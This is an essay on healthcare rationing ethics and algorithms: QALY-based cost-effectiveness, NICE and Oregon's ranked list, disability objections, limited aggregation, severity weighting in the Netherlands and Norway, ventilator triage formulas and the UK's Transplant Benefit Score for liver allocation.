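# Algorithmic resource allocation and aggregation: lessons from healthcare priority-setting

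## How do health systems ration care, and what goes wrong when they only add up QALYs?

Healthcare priority-setting, often called rationing, means deciding which treatments a health system will pay for when it cannot pay for all of them. Every health system does this, some through published rules and others through waiting lists, prices or strict limits on who qualifies. Philosophers and health economists have argued for decades over what the rules should be. Much of the argument is about whether a system should aim for the largest total gain in health or give priority to the people with the strongest claims, where a person's claim is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she is. People who design algorithms to rank patients, distribute public services or restrict what millions of users may do face the same choice, but health systems have faced it for longer and with real budgets.

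### A price for a year of life

Health budgets are limited, so money a hospital spends on one patient's cancer drug can't go towards another patient's hip replacement. To compare such different uses of money, economists usually measure health benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They multiply years of life by a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 equal seven QALYs.

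Researchers get the weights by asking people. One method is to ask how many healthy years they would accept in exchange for more years with an illness (Romero, 2015, *What's a Life Worth?*). Respondents in one study judged ten years with frequent seizures about as good as three in perfect health, which gives a weight of roughly 0.3.

Romero also compares two childhood conditions. Mild asthma has an average weight of 0.91 and severe seizure disorder 0.70. Restoring a child to full health for 60 years therefore gains 5.4 QALYs for asthma (0.09 × 60) and 18 for the seizure disorder (0.30 × 60). If each cure cost $1 million, a QALY would cost about $185,000 for asthma and $55,500 for the seizure disorder, so a system seeking the most health for its money would cure the seizure disorder first. The two seizure weights, 0.3 and 0.7, come from different studies of somewhat different conditions, but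 the gap between them suggests how imprecise these numbers can be.

To turn a cost per QALY into a decision, a health system needs a cost-effectiveness threshold, the most it will normally pay for one additional QALY. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service must fund. In April 2026, its standard threshold rose from £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to a new range of £25,000 to £35,000. No government had changed the old range since NICE's creation in 1999. The increase was a political decision, because the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* gave ministers the power to set the threshold themselves.

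Suppose a new drug costs £60,000 more than the existing treatment and yields two more QALYs. Each extra QALY then costs £30,000, which is inside the range. *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* (Badano, 2017) describes how NICE's committees use this range. Below the lower figure, cost-effectiveness is normally enough to justify approval. Above it, a committee needs other reasons, such as the severity of the disease or the disadvantage of the patients, and above the upper figure those reasons have to be exceptionally strong. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000.

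NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year under the higher threshold. It already evaluates about 70 a year and recommends 91% of them. The drug industry's trade body estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Such an estimate counts the people who gain a medicine but not those who lose another service because the money went on drugs.

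### Oregon's list

While NICE judges treatments one at a time, Oregon tried to rank all of them at once. In 1987 the state stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans, and a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia died waiting for a bone marrow transplant. *Retracing the Oregon trail* (Ham, 1998) traces the reform to his death. In 1989 the legislature agreed to extend Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line and to pay for this by covering fewer services. A new Health Services Commission would rank the services, and the legislature would fund them from the top of the list down until the money ran out.

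The commission began with a formula, which it applied to about 1,600 pairs of a condition and a treatment. For each pair, it listed the possible outcomes with and without treatment, multiplied each outcome's probability by its quality weight, and took the difference between the two totals (Baker, 1999, in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*). It then multiplied that difference by the number of years the effect would last and divided the cost by the result. The quality weights came from a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians.

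The first list appeared in 1990, and almost nobody could defend it. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) reported that it ranked treatment for thumb-sucking and acute headaches well above treatment for cystic fibrosis. The most famous comparison is between tooth capping and surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can cause fatal internal bleeding. The physician David Hadorn published the commission's figures for both in *JAMA* in 1991.

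| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality weight | Years it lasts | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth capping | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | about $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 34.08 | about $118 |

The surgery does over a hundred times as much good for the person who gets it, but it also costs over a hundred times as much. The two treatments' ratios of cost to benefit are therefore equal to within rounding, and the commission's list ranked tooth capping 371st and the surgery 372nd. The price of one operation buys about 105 tooth caps, which together produce about 34 QALYs. This calculation gives no weight to the fact that the surgery's 34 QALYs all go to one woman who would otherwise die.

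But a service's rank matters only in determining which side of the funding line it falls on, and at under $120 per QALY, both of these services would be bargains for any health system. The greater danger was further down the list. DiPrete and Coffman, two members of the state's staff, recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that cheap, effective treatments for unimportant conditions ranked above moderately expensive, moderately effective treatments for very serious ones. If the funding line had fallen between them, the state would have paid for the first group and refused the second.

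The commission dropped the formula and sorted treatments into 17 broad categories, which it ranked by importance, starting with acute fatal conditions where treatment prevents death and brings full recovery. It used effectiveness and cost only to order treatments within each category. The commissioners then moved over 70% of the items by hand because their positions still looked wrong. By mid-1991 the list had 709 items, and the legislature had agreed to fund the first 587, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Slipped-disc surgery, at number 588, was the first treatment excluded.

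People still disagree about what failed. David Eddy, a physician and expert in cost-effectiveness analysis, defended the method. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to *JAMA*, summarises his diagnosis that the cost data contained errors, the survey described health states too vaguely, and the formula left out things people value. Eddy also thought some critics had ignored the cost side, and that a method that only confirmed prior opinion would be useless.

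There is good evidence for the complaint about data. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared the order of the list with cost-effectiveness estimates from published studies. If the 1990 list had really ranked services by cost-effectiveness, the two orders should have agreed closely, but their correlation was −0.08, effectively zero. The correlation was higher for the 1991 list, at 0.39, even though the commission had abandoned the formula by then. The 1990 list was therefore a poor example of cost-effectiveness analysis.

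Better data would not have removed the difficulty, however. DiPrete and Coffman concluded that the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it. Even with exact figures, as long as a capped tooth is worth something, capping teeth will rank above saving a life if the price of a cap is low enough. Accurate data would only establish that price. Eddy was right that comparing one cap with one operation is unfair, but even when the comparison is fairly made, between 105 people with bad teeth and one woman who may die, many people still side with the woman.

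The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the phrase "rule of rescue" for the urge to save whoever is in immediate danger. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* quotes his suspicion that this urge is "more instinctive than rational". Oregon's hand adjustments could therefore be read as a bias returning, but they could also be a correct response to something that aggregation, the adding up of benefits to different people, leaves out.

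### The disability objection

In August 1992 the federal health department refused to approve Oregon's revised list, saying that the ranking rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less. Much of the refusal, reproduced in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024), concerns the telephone survey. People without a disability tend to rate life with that disability lower than people who have it, and the commission had noticed the same pattern in its own results. The survey also affected the ranking, since replacing its values with a flat weight of 0.5 would have moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one by 161. Oregon stopped using the survey and won approval in March 1993.

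Asking better-informed people would improve the weights but would not fully answer the objection. *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities* (John, Millum and Wasserman, 2016) gives an example in which Valentina and Deepak will both die without a liver transplant, and either would live 20 years with one. Valentina is otherwise healthy, while Deepak has paraplegia, which is given a weight of 0.55 in the example. Saving her yields 20 QALYs and saving him yields 11, so maximizing QALYs would give her the liver. Many people think the two should have equal priority, including people who accept that paraplegia lowers quality of life.

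A health system that measures length and quality of life on a single scale cannot treat all lives as equally worth saving and still put a value on improving them. Health economists call this the QALY trap. The system could treat lives equally by counting every year of life saved as a full year, whatever the patient's condition. A year with paraplegia would then score the same as a year without it, so curing paraplegia would add nothing to the score.

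Philosophers have proposed several solutions, and John and colleagues find fault with each. John Harris would save as many lives as possible first and improve lives only with the resources that remain. This would put extending one person's life by a few days ahead of relieving any number of people of lifelong pain. The health researcher Peter Ubel and his co-authors would treat saving and curing as separate decisions, and would give a life-saving treatment no extra credit for also curing the patient. Under their approach, a health system would pay more for two treatments, one that saves a patient and one that cures her, than for a single treatment that does both.

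The philosopher Frances Kamm accepts that the ranking is circular. Saving a healthy patient is as good as saving an unhealthy one, and as good as saving and curing an unhealthy one, yet saving and curing is better than saving alone. Her procedure for choosing among these options has an awkward result. Doctors who are about to toss a coin between a healthy and an unhealthy patient must send the unhealthy one away if a third patient arrives whom they could both save and cure.

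John and colleagues' own answer is a moderate prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. Deepak's disability still reduces his gain to 11 QALYs, but those QALYs now count for more. A cure for paraplegia keeps its value, because it still adds QALYs to the life of someone badly off. This escapes the trap, but it treats the two patients equally only if the weight happens to be about 1.8. A smaller weight leaves Valentina ahead, and a larger one puts Deepak first.

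The reply also depends on the assumption that Deepak is worse off. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that many disabilities make a life different without making it worse overall. If that is true of paraplegia, its quality weight should be close to 1, and most of the gap between the two patients was a measurement error. John and colleagues agree that standard weights are far too low for most disabilities, but they point out that the argument is much harder to make for a condition such as Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which causes progressive loss of movement and early death.

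### Daniels's problems and his procedure

A health system that gives extra weight to disadvantage must also decide how large that weight should be. Norman Daniels, an American philosopher who extended John Rawls's theory of justice to health, thought that no general principle could settle this. In 1994 he listed four rationing problems that he considered unsolved.

The first problem is how to weigh fair chances against best outcomes. If one patient would live twenty years with the only available liver and another would live ten, should the first simply get it, or does the second deserve some chance, perhaps through a weighted lottery? The second problem is how much priority to give the worst off. Giving them none seems callous, but giving them absolute priority could spend the whole budget on tiny gains for the very sickest. The third is aggregation, or when modest benefits to many people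 outweigh a large benefit to a few, as in Oregon's dental example. The last concerns democracy. When does a fair public process settle what is just, and when can its result be wrong? Oregon surveyed the public and held hearings, but a federal department then rejected the survey as prejudiced.

Daniels argued that theories of justice are too coarse to pick one answer to such questions and that reasonable people will go on disagreeing, though he did not think the questions unanswerable in a particular case. He therefore turned from principles to procedure. With the psychiatrist James Sabin, he developed "accountability for reasonableness", under which a rationing decision is fair if the process behind it meets four conditions.

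Publicity requires the decision-maker to state its decisions and reasons openly, so that a patient who cannot get a drug can find out why. Relevance requires those reasons to explain how the decision-maker seeks value for money in meeting the varied needs of a defined population. People who are willing to justify their own proposals to others must also be able to accept the reasons as relevant. Revision and appeals means that patients and doctors can challenge a decision, and that new evidence can overturn it. Regulation means that somebody enforces the other three conditions. Badano notes that the British health service, the Mexican government and the World Health Organization have all used the scheme as a guide, and that Daniels regarded NICE as a success for the scheme.

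Badano objects that requiring reasons to be relevant excludes almost nothing. Nearly any consideration bears somehow on value for money, so committees collect long lists of criteria with no rule for weighing them. They have to rely on intuition, and since nobody can fully explain an intuition, habit and lobbying can influence the result unnoticed. Oregon's experience supports this objection to some extent, because the commissioners moved most of the list by hand even though their process was about as public as rationing has ever been.

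Badano's other charge is against cost-effectiveness itself. Adding up QALYs weighs one person's loss against other people's gains as if they all belonged to a single person, which was Rawls's complaint against utilitarianism. Defenders answer that the sum counts everyone equally. Badano replies that equal counting is not enough, because a person can also give equal weight to all her own interests, and that doesn't make them separate people. Accountability for reasonableness lets a committee give cost-effectiveness nearly as much weight as it likes, so long as it is not the only criterion.

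Oregon's two treatments provide a simple test of Daniels's conditions. Suppose a committee has money for either 105 tooth caps or one operation for ectopic pregnancy. It chooses the caps and publishes its reason. After weighing how severe both problems are, it found that the options give about the same health per dollar, but the caps help 105 people instead of one. It hears the woman's appeal and rejects it, and a regulator oversees the whole process. The committee has met every one of Daniels's conditions. He could say that no reasonable person would accept its reason, but health per dollar and the number of people helped are plainly relevant to value for money in meeting a population's needs, so he would need some other ground for rejecting it. His view is more convincing when the options are closer together, because people do disagree reasonably about those and a fair hearing may be the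 most that anyone can offer. For the woman with the ectopic pregnancy, a fair hearing is not enough without a principle that limits what a committee may decide, whether that is extra weight for severity or a rule that small claims cannot be added up to outweigh one as grave as hers.

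## When may many smaller claims outweigh one grave claim?

A rule that stops small claims from adding up also needs a definition of "small". Philosophers usually approach this by comparing two choices. In both, a health service can save a young adult from fatal appendicitis. The alternative is to prevent some number of cases of paraplegia in the first choice, and to spare some number of people a mild, day-long headache in the second. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends the common view that preventing enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over saving one life, but that preventing headaches should not, however many there are.

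Most familiar theories are not consistent with both the judgment that no number of headaches outweighs one life and the judgment that enough cases of paraplegia do. Full aggregation lets enough small benefits outweigh any large one, so enough headaches would outweigh the life. A rule of always helping the worst-off person implies that not even a billion cases of paraplegia would. Accepting both judgments requires limited aggregation, the view that smaller claims may add up against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in strength.

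Philosophers often call the mixed answer common sense, but the evidence for that is modest. In an online survey that Voorhoeve cites, 64% of 532 respondents gave it, but most of them were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) put similar dilemmas to a representative sample of 389 people in the UK. To their surprise, 44% did not always put the more severe condition first when the two groups were the same size, although all of these theories require doing so. Among the rest, more than half gave answers that fit limited aggregation, and only a fifth gave answers that fit full aggregation. Even so, less than a third of the whole sample may have supported limited aggregation.

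### Comparing people one at a time

In Frances Kamm's best-known argument, a doctor can save only one of two dying people, but saving the second would also cure a bystander's sore throat. Anyone who counts every benefit would save the second person because of the sore throat. Kamm thinks this would wrong the first, who would lose an equal chance of survival for the sake of something trivial. *On limited aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) summarises her Principle of Irrelevant Utilities as the view that some gains and losses are too small to count in a decision when other people have much more at stake.

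This rests on the idea of comparing people one by one. Nobody suffers the total of a million headaches, and the dying patient's claim is stronger than each headache sufferer's. But it is also stronger than the claim of each person facing paraplegia, so one-by-one comparison alone would never let numbers count. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that a plausible morality would show the influence of both adding up claims and comparing individuals.

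Kamm combines them by appealing to respect. She thinks it would be disrespectful to leave someone to die in order to help people facing paraplegia, but not in order to help people facing quadriplegia. Her limit is therefore stricter than Voorhoeve's, and they disagree about one of the cases that limited aggregation is meant to explain.

### Voorhoeve's rule

Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, calls his version Aggregate Relevant Claims. It works in four steps:

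1. Rate the strength of each person's claim.
2. Compare each claim with the strongest claim competing against it, and discard those that are too weak beside it.
3. For each option, add up the strengths of the claims that remain.
4. Choose the option with the largest sum.

Voorhoeve tests whether a claim is too weak to count against a graver one by asking whether a person could permissibly put her own claim first. Suppose she could spend her own money either on preventing her paraplegia or on curing a stranger's terminal illness. Giving the money to the stranger would be admirable, but she is not morally required to do so, so her claim is relevant to the stranger's. If she faced only a headache, she could not justifiably put herself first, so her claim would be irrelevant. Voorhoeve admits that this test does not draw a precise line between relevant and irrelevant claims. It is also not obvious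 why a person's permission to favour herself should determine which claims a public service may count, since the service is choosing between other people's claims.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, a claim to be saved from death might have a strength of 100, a claim to be saved from losing an arm 30, and a claim to be saved from losing a finger 9. A claim counts only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim.

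| Choice | Sums after discarding | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ten arms or one life | 300 against 100 | The arms |
| 100 fingers or ten arms | 900 against 300 | The fingers |
| One life or 100 fingers | 100 against 0, because 9 is less than 25 | The life |

### The cycle

Each result looks reasonable alone, but together they form a cycle. A health service cannot rank the three options, because whichever it puts first, another beats it. If a committee compares them two at a time instead, the order of the comparisons determines who gets help. If it starts with the life and the arms, the arms win and then lose to the fingers. If it starts with the arms and the fingers, the fingers win and then lose to the life. If it starts with the life and the fingers, the life wins and then loses to the arms.

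When all three options are available at once, Voorhoeve's rule does give an answer. The life is now the strongest claim, so the fingers no longer count and the arms win by 300 to 100. But if nobody were dying, the fingers would win. Critics including Derek Parfit and Alastair Norcross find this perplexing. The service would have to find out whether it could save the dying person, even though it would not save her either way.

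Voorhoeve replies that promises work the same way. If you have a spare room, you may keep it to yourself, although giving it to an asylum seeker would be generous. Then an old friend asks for a stay you once promised. That request rules out keeping the room empty just for your own comfort, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker. In the same way, the dying person's claim rules out saving the fingers, even though saving the arms takes priority over saving her.

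Defenders also deny that "ought to be chosen over" must be transitive. Tomlin, who accepts this reply, points out that even a utilitarian's choices can form a cycle. Suppose that bystanders would rather see candidate A get a prize than B, and B than C, but C would be uniquely miserable about losing to A. Then A should beat B, B should beat C, and C should beat A. Describing the options more fully can remove the cycle, by treating "sparing the fingers" and "sparing the fingers while someone dies" as different options. That is a good answer for someone making a single choice with all the facts in view, but it is less useful to an agency writing a list like Oregon's, which must give finger surgery one position before anyone knows what it will compete with.

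### Mixed groups and shared budgets

Tomlin's own objections begin with groups whose members have different needs. For example, a lifeboat is heading for 100 people who will each lose a finger, instead of ten who will each lose an arm. The crew then learns that someone in the larger group is dying. If every claim has to be relevant to the strongest one anywhere, the fingers no longer count. The larger group now scores 100, from the dying person alone, and the smaller one scores 300, so the boat must turn around. The larger group loses its rescue because the dying person is in it, which does not show her respect.

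A defender could instead compare each claim only with claims on the other side. The lifeboat then stays on course, but the rule gives the wrong result in another case. Four arms outweigh one life by 120 to 100. Then three fingers are added to the life's side and a billion fingers to the arms' side. The three fingers count because they are compared with arms, but the billion don't because they are compared with a life. The life's side now wins by 127 to 120, even though a billion fingers are lost along with the arms.

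Tomlin tries two more versions, finds similar faults, and suspects that no version can avoid them all. This problem is more damaging than the cycle because it doesn't depend on adding a third option. Voorhoeve considers only cases in which the claims on each side are either all relevant or all irrelevant, but patients with the same diagnosis rarely have equal needs. Under a more promising repair, which Victor Tadros has developed, we first check whether enough relevant claims match the strongest claim, then move to the next strongest, and so on. Tomlin worries that a single headache could then determine whether thousands of people live.

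Health budgets raise a further difficulty for Voorhoeve's rule, which covers claims that cannot be met together. Suppose a hospital has $1 million, two patients need life-saving operations at $500,000 each, and a billion people each need a headache pill that costs a tenth of a cent. The hospital could meet any two people's claims, but not everyone's. One could extend the rule by comparing every claim with the strongest in the whole pool. But if the only dying patient is very cheap to treat, the hospital would save her whether or not it treated the others, and her claim would still exclude a large group of people with mild impairments that are cheap to treat.

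It could avoid this by settling the strongest claim first and then starting again with the remaining money. That works if the hospital saves the dying patient, but otherwise it is unclear how much of the money that might have saved her may go to far smaller claims.

Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, turns the cycle into a problem about uncertainty. A captain has medicine for one of three islands. Without it, one person on A will die, 1,000 people on B will each lose an arm, and a million people on C will each lose a finger. Because of fog, the captain knows only that one island is close and another is further away, and that people on the further one would have a stressful wait. Three possibilities are equally likely: A is close and B is far, B is close and C is far, or C is close and A is far.

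In every one of them, limited aggregation favours the further island. But each islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever policy the captain follows, and heading for the closer island spares them the wait, so all 1,001,001 would vote for it. Defenders can judge options ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, which favours the closer island, or ex post, by how people end up, which favours the further one. Either way they give up a principle that looked obvious, and the choice matters for any policy that spreads risk.

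### Weighting gains by lifetime health

Ole Frithjof Norheim, a physician and ethicist at the University of Bergen, keeps adding but changes what goes into the sum. Ottersen, Mæstad and Norheim (2014), in *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting*, define the worse off as those who will have had fewer QALYs over their entire lives, and give their gains more weight. The value of a programme is then

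w(h₁) × g₁ + w(h₂) × g₂ + …

where g is the number of QALYs a person gains, h is her lifetime total without the treatment, and the weight w(h) falls as h rises. Every option gets a number, so no cycle can arise.

To estimate the weights, Ottersen and colleagues asked Norwegian medical and dental students to consider a reference programme that gave ten more QALYs to people who would otherwise have 70. The students said how many QALYs a worse-off group would have to gain for its programme to be equally important. If a student answered x, the weight for that group was 10/x, so an answer of four gave each QALY the group gained a weight of 2.5.

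The median weights were 3.3 for people with ten lifetime QALYs, 2.5 for 25, 1.7 for 40 and 1.3 for 55. With these weights, five QALYs for someone who would otherwise have 25 count as 12.5, which is more than ten QALYs for someone who would otherwise have 70. For large gains, *A flexible formula for incorporating distributive concerns into cost-effectiveness analyses* (Haaland, Lindemark and Johansson, 2019) reduces the weight gradually as the person's lifetime total rises.

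Only 96 students took part, and 66 gave answers complete and consistent enough to use in the main calculation. Almost all of them wanted some compromise between maximising total health and helping the worst off, but they disagreed about the bottom of the scale. If an infant and a 25-year-old would each gain five QALYs, the lifetime view favours the infant. When the students ranked the groups directly, only 47% put people with ten lifetime QALYs ahead of people with 25.

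Herlitz, in *Against lifetime QALY prioritarianism*, accepts that benefits to the worse off matter more but thinks that lifetime QALYs are a poor measure of who is worse off. In one example, two people each have 35 lifetime QALYs, but one dies at 40 and the other at 80. Herlitz finds it absurd to treat them as equally badly off, because the second person has 40 more years in which to love people and see children grow up. A defender of the lifetime measure could answer that the second person must also have had much worse health, averaging about 0.44 QALYs a year against 0.88. If the longer life is still clearly better, the quality weights may be at fault.

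Herlitz also argues that ill health is worse for someone surrounded by healthy people. Juth, Gustavsson and Sandman (2025) disagree in *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare*, arguing that your illness would be no less severe if everyone else became as ill as you are. They seem right about severity itself, but Herlitz could reply that inequality causes a separate harm, for instance by excluding sick people from jobs and politics.

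Even when graver claims get extra weight, however, enough headaches can still outweigh a grave claim. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe a very mild condition that costs a person a thousandth of a QALY each year from age 20 to 80, or 0.06 QALYs in all. Someone who dies at 20 loses 60 QALYs, so without weights 1,000 mild cases equal one death. If the death counts three times as much, it takes 3,000. Any finite weight raises the number of mild cases needed, but enough of them will still outweigh the death. As a result, Voorhoeve notes elsewhere, someone using the same calculation could reject a treatment for toenail fungus in the Netherlands but approve it in China, because China has more people.

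Ensuring that no number of very small claims can outweigh a grave one requires bringing back a barrier between them. *Double Threshold Prioritarianism* (Ehlert, 2025) develops a proposal that divides people into the worst off, the moderately badly off and the best off. Gains to the best off can never outweigh gains to the worst off, but large enough gains to the middle group can, and still larger gains to the best off can outweigh those. This is the same cycle as in the example of the life, arms and fingers. A theory that answers "yes" for paraplegia and "no" for headaches seems bound to run into some version of it, whereas a consistent ranking has to allow 3,000 very mild ailments to outweigh a death. For an agency that has to publish a ranking, that is probably easier to accept than a cycle, provided that the agency sets the weights high enough.

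### The Dutch cut-off

The Netherlands has tried to combine a ranking of conditions by severity with a barrier that excludes minor ones. In 2006 an official advisory council proposed that public insurance should pay nothing for conditions that cause a patient to lose less than 0.1 QALY a year. For more severe conditions, it would pay at most €80,000 per QALY multiplied by the condition's annual burden, on a scale from 0 (no health problem) to 1 (death).

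*Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* (Voorhoeve, 2020) works out the consequences. Toenail fungus fell below the threshold, while erectile dysfunction, at 0.1, just reached it. Preventing 600 ten-year cases of erectile dysfunction would have been worth €4.8 million, the same as saving a 20-year-old's life. Preventing twelve cases of paraplegia in 20-year-olds would have been worth more than saving that life.

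The government rejected the plan, apparently because it did not want to put a price on life, but a new coalition endorsed the plan's outline in 2012. By 2023, according to Luptakova and Voorhoeve, the national healthcare institute was judging treatments cost-effective up to €20,000 per QALY for burdens of 0.1 to 0.4, up to €50,000 for 0.4 to 0.7, and up to €80,000 above 0.7. People with burdens below 0.1 still had no claim on money that could save lives. In September 2025, Juth and colleagues still listed the Netherlands among the countries that pay more per QALY for more severe conditions.

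Unlike Voorhoeve's relevance test, the Dutch cut-off stays the same whichever claims are competing. This prevents the cycle, because if losing a finger falls below the line, it never counts, even against losing an arm. But a fixed annual line can exclude serious losses. A condition with a burden of 0.09 that lasts for 60 years deprives a patient of 5.4 QALYs, and Voorhoeve thinks nobody has to give up five years of life to save a stranger. He would measure the burden over a lifetime and tentatively set the line at about a third of a QALY, or four months of healthy life.

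The economist and philosopher John Broome doubts that any such line fits medical practice. British hospitals give patients painkillers for headaches, and Broome has never heard anyone object, though the cost eventually adds up to enough to cure a few severely ill people. Voorhoeve answers that comfort helps patients recover and makes taxpayers more willing to fund the service. Minor conditions also sometimes turn serious, as when a fungal infection of the nail spreads, and treating everyone can be cheaper than identifying the dangerous cases in advance. These replies justify much minor treatment, but they rely on larger benefits elsewhere. If a headache pill relieved only the headache and competed for funds with saving a life, Voorhoeve would have to refuse it.

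### Norway's severity criterion

Norway has no comparable cut-off. Its health service weighs three criteria together: the benefit of a treatment, the resources it uses and the severity of the condition. These criteria apply to both hospitals and municipal services, and to decisions about individual patients and whole groups (Frich and Solberg, 2025, *Bruk av prioriteringskriteriene på gruppe- og individnivå*).

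Norheim chaired the commission whose 2014 work this system builds on. A later government white paper, *Nytte, ressurs og alvorlighet*, calls it the Norheim committee. The commission proposed giving more priority to people who lose more good years over a lifetime. Under its weights, a QALY for someone with a large health burden counted three times as much as one for someone with a small burden, and one and a half times as much as one for someone in between. These weights raise the number of mild cases from 1,000 to 3,000.

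The government's 2016 white paper kept priority for the worse off but replaced lifetime loss with severity. A further white paper came before parliament in June 2025. Its main goal, according to Stortinget's *Innstilling fra helse- og omsorgskomiteen om Helse for alle*, is the greatest possible health gain for the population, together with a special obligation to people with the most serious conditions and the greatest needs.

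*Appraising Drugs Based on Cost-effectiveness and Severity of Disease* explains that officials appraising new drugs measure severity mainly by the future health that patients stand to lose. Suppose two 70-year-olds will each lose five QALYs without a new drug. One has been healthy all her life, and the other has spent 30 years in pain. Their conditions are equally severe on that measure, but Norheim's lifetime view would give priority to the patient who has been in pain.

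## What do triage and transplant algorithms maximise, and who loses?

A hospital with one free ventilator or one donor liver has to choose which patient gets it. Transplant services usually do this with a formula that scores everyone on a waiting list. The ranking depends on the formula's target variable, the quantity its designers chose for it to predict or maximise.

The target could be the greatest need, which puts first whoever will do worst without treatment. It could be the best outcome, which puts first whoever will do best with treatment. Or it could be the greatest gain, which puts first whoever has the largest difference between the two. With invented survival chances, each target gives the same ventilator to a different patient:

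| Patient | Survival without the ventilator | Survival with it | Gain | First by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 15% | 10 points | Greatest need |
| Ben | 30% | 80% | 50 points | Greatest gain |
| Chloe | 85% | 95% | 10 points | Best outcome |

### Triage in a crisis

Hospitals normally treat the sickest patients first, but under many emergency guidelines they switch to the patients most likely to survive when supplies run short. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) cites New York's 2015 ventilator guidelines, which aimed to save the most lives and so would favour Ben, the patient a ventilator would most likely save. Italian advice during the Covid-19 pandemic favoured people with a much greater probability of survival and a longer life expectancy. Read literally, it would favour Chloe.

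The three economists noticed a logical problem with such a switch. Suppose a ventilator doubles a patient's chance of survival, and two patients have chances of 20% and 40% without it. If the weaker patient gets it, both have a 40% chance. If the stronger one gets it, the chances are 20% and 80%, an average of 50%. Now suppose the hospital calls any welfare level below 0.45 a crisis. In a crisis, it maximises the average chance of survival. Otherwise, it helps the worst-off patient and measures welfare by that patient's chance.

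Whether the hospital assumes a crisis or normal times, the result contradicts its assumption. If it assumes a crisis, it treats the stronger patient and reaches 0.50, which means there was no crisis. If it assumes normal times, it treats the weaker patient and reaches only 0.40, which means there was a crisis.

Echenique and colleagues avoid this by making the change gradual. In their simplest version, the welfare level v also sets how much weight the worst-off patient gets:

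v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum, which gives v = average / (1 + average − minimum)

In the example, treating the weaker patient scores 0.40 and treating the stronger one about 0.38, so the weaker patient gets the ventilator. If a disaster halves both patients' starting chances, the scores become 0.20 and about 0.22, and the stronger patient gets it.

The formula makes the switch consistent but doesn't show that it is right. The same paper also gives consistent rules that give the worst off more priority as conditions deteriorate. Part of the result comes from looking only at the minimum. When there are too few ventilators for all the weaker patients, someone remains at the minimum whatever the hospital does, so helping the rest of them doesn't raise it, though a prioritarian would still count that help.

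### How the UK ranks liver patients

Most countries rank liver patients by urgency, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, while the UK has ranked most adults by predicted benefit since March 2018. Before then, the UK allocated livers to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need.

The change began in 2013, when a working group set out to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how the developers built one statistical model of survival on the list and another of survival after a transplant, then simulated who would have received livers under each model alone and under a score combining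 the two. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most life years overall.

The result was the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS). NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out how the scheme offers a liver from an adult donor who has died of brain-stem death:

1. Super-urgent patients and several smaller groups get the first offers. If the liver is suitable for splitting, children and small adults also come before the main adult list.
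2. A random draw sends 90% of the remaining livers to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. The other 10% go to patients with certain less common syndromes, in order of waiting time.
3. For each patient on the main list whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's, the algorithm predicts survival with this particular liver and survival without a transplant.
4. It subtracts survival without a transplant from survival with one. Within each blood-group tier, the patient with the largest difference gets the offer.

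The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, and six about the donor. Both predictions cover only the next five years, so nobody's expected survival can exceed about 1,826 days.

### Why older patients score higher

*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) found that the system favoured older patients over younger ones, even though it ranks people by years gained. The study used the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom an Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed between 2002 and 2023, of whom 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to join the waiting list. The researchers combined the records with representative synthetic data, calculated the scores, and compared patients aged 60 or over with those aged 25 to 49.

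| Median | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease severity (UKELD, an older UK score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| TBS | 1,317 | 706 |

(The scores differ slightly from the two predictions subtracted because each figure is a separate median.)

The two groups were equally ill by the earlier measure, but the older group's median score was nearly twice as high. About three-quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116, while three-quarters of the younger ones scored below 1,095. Older patients could score high enough that they would probably receive an offer even with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to score that high.

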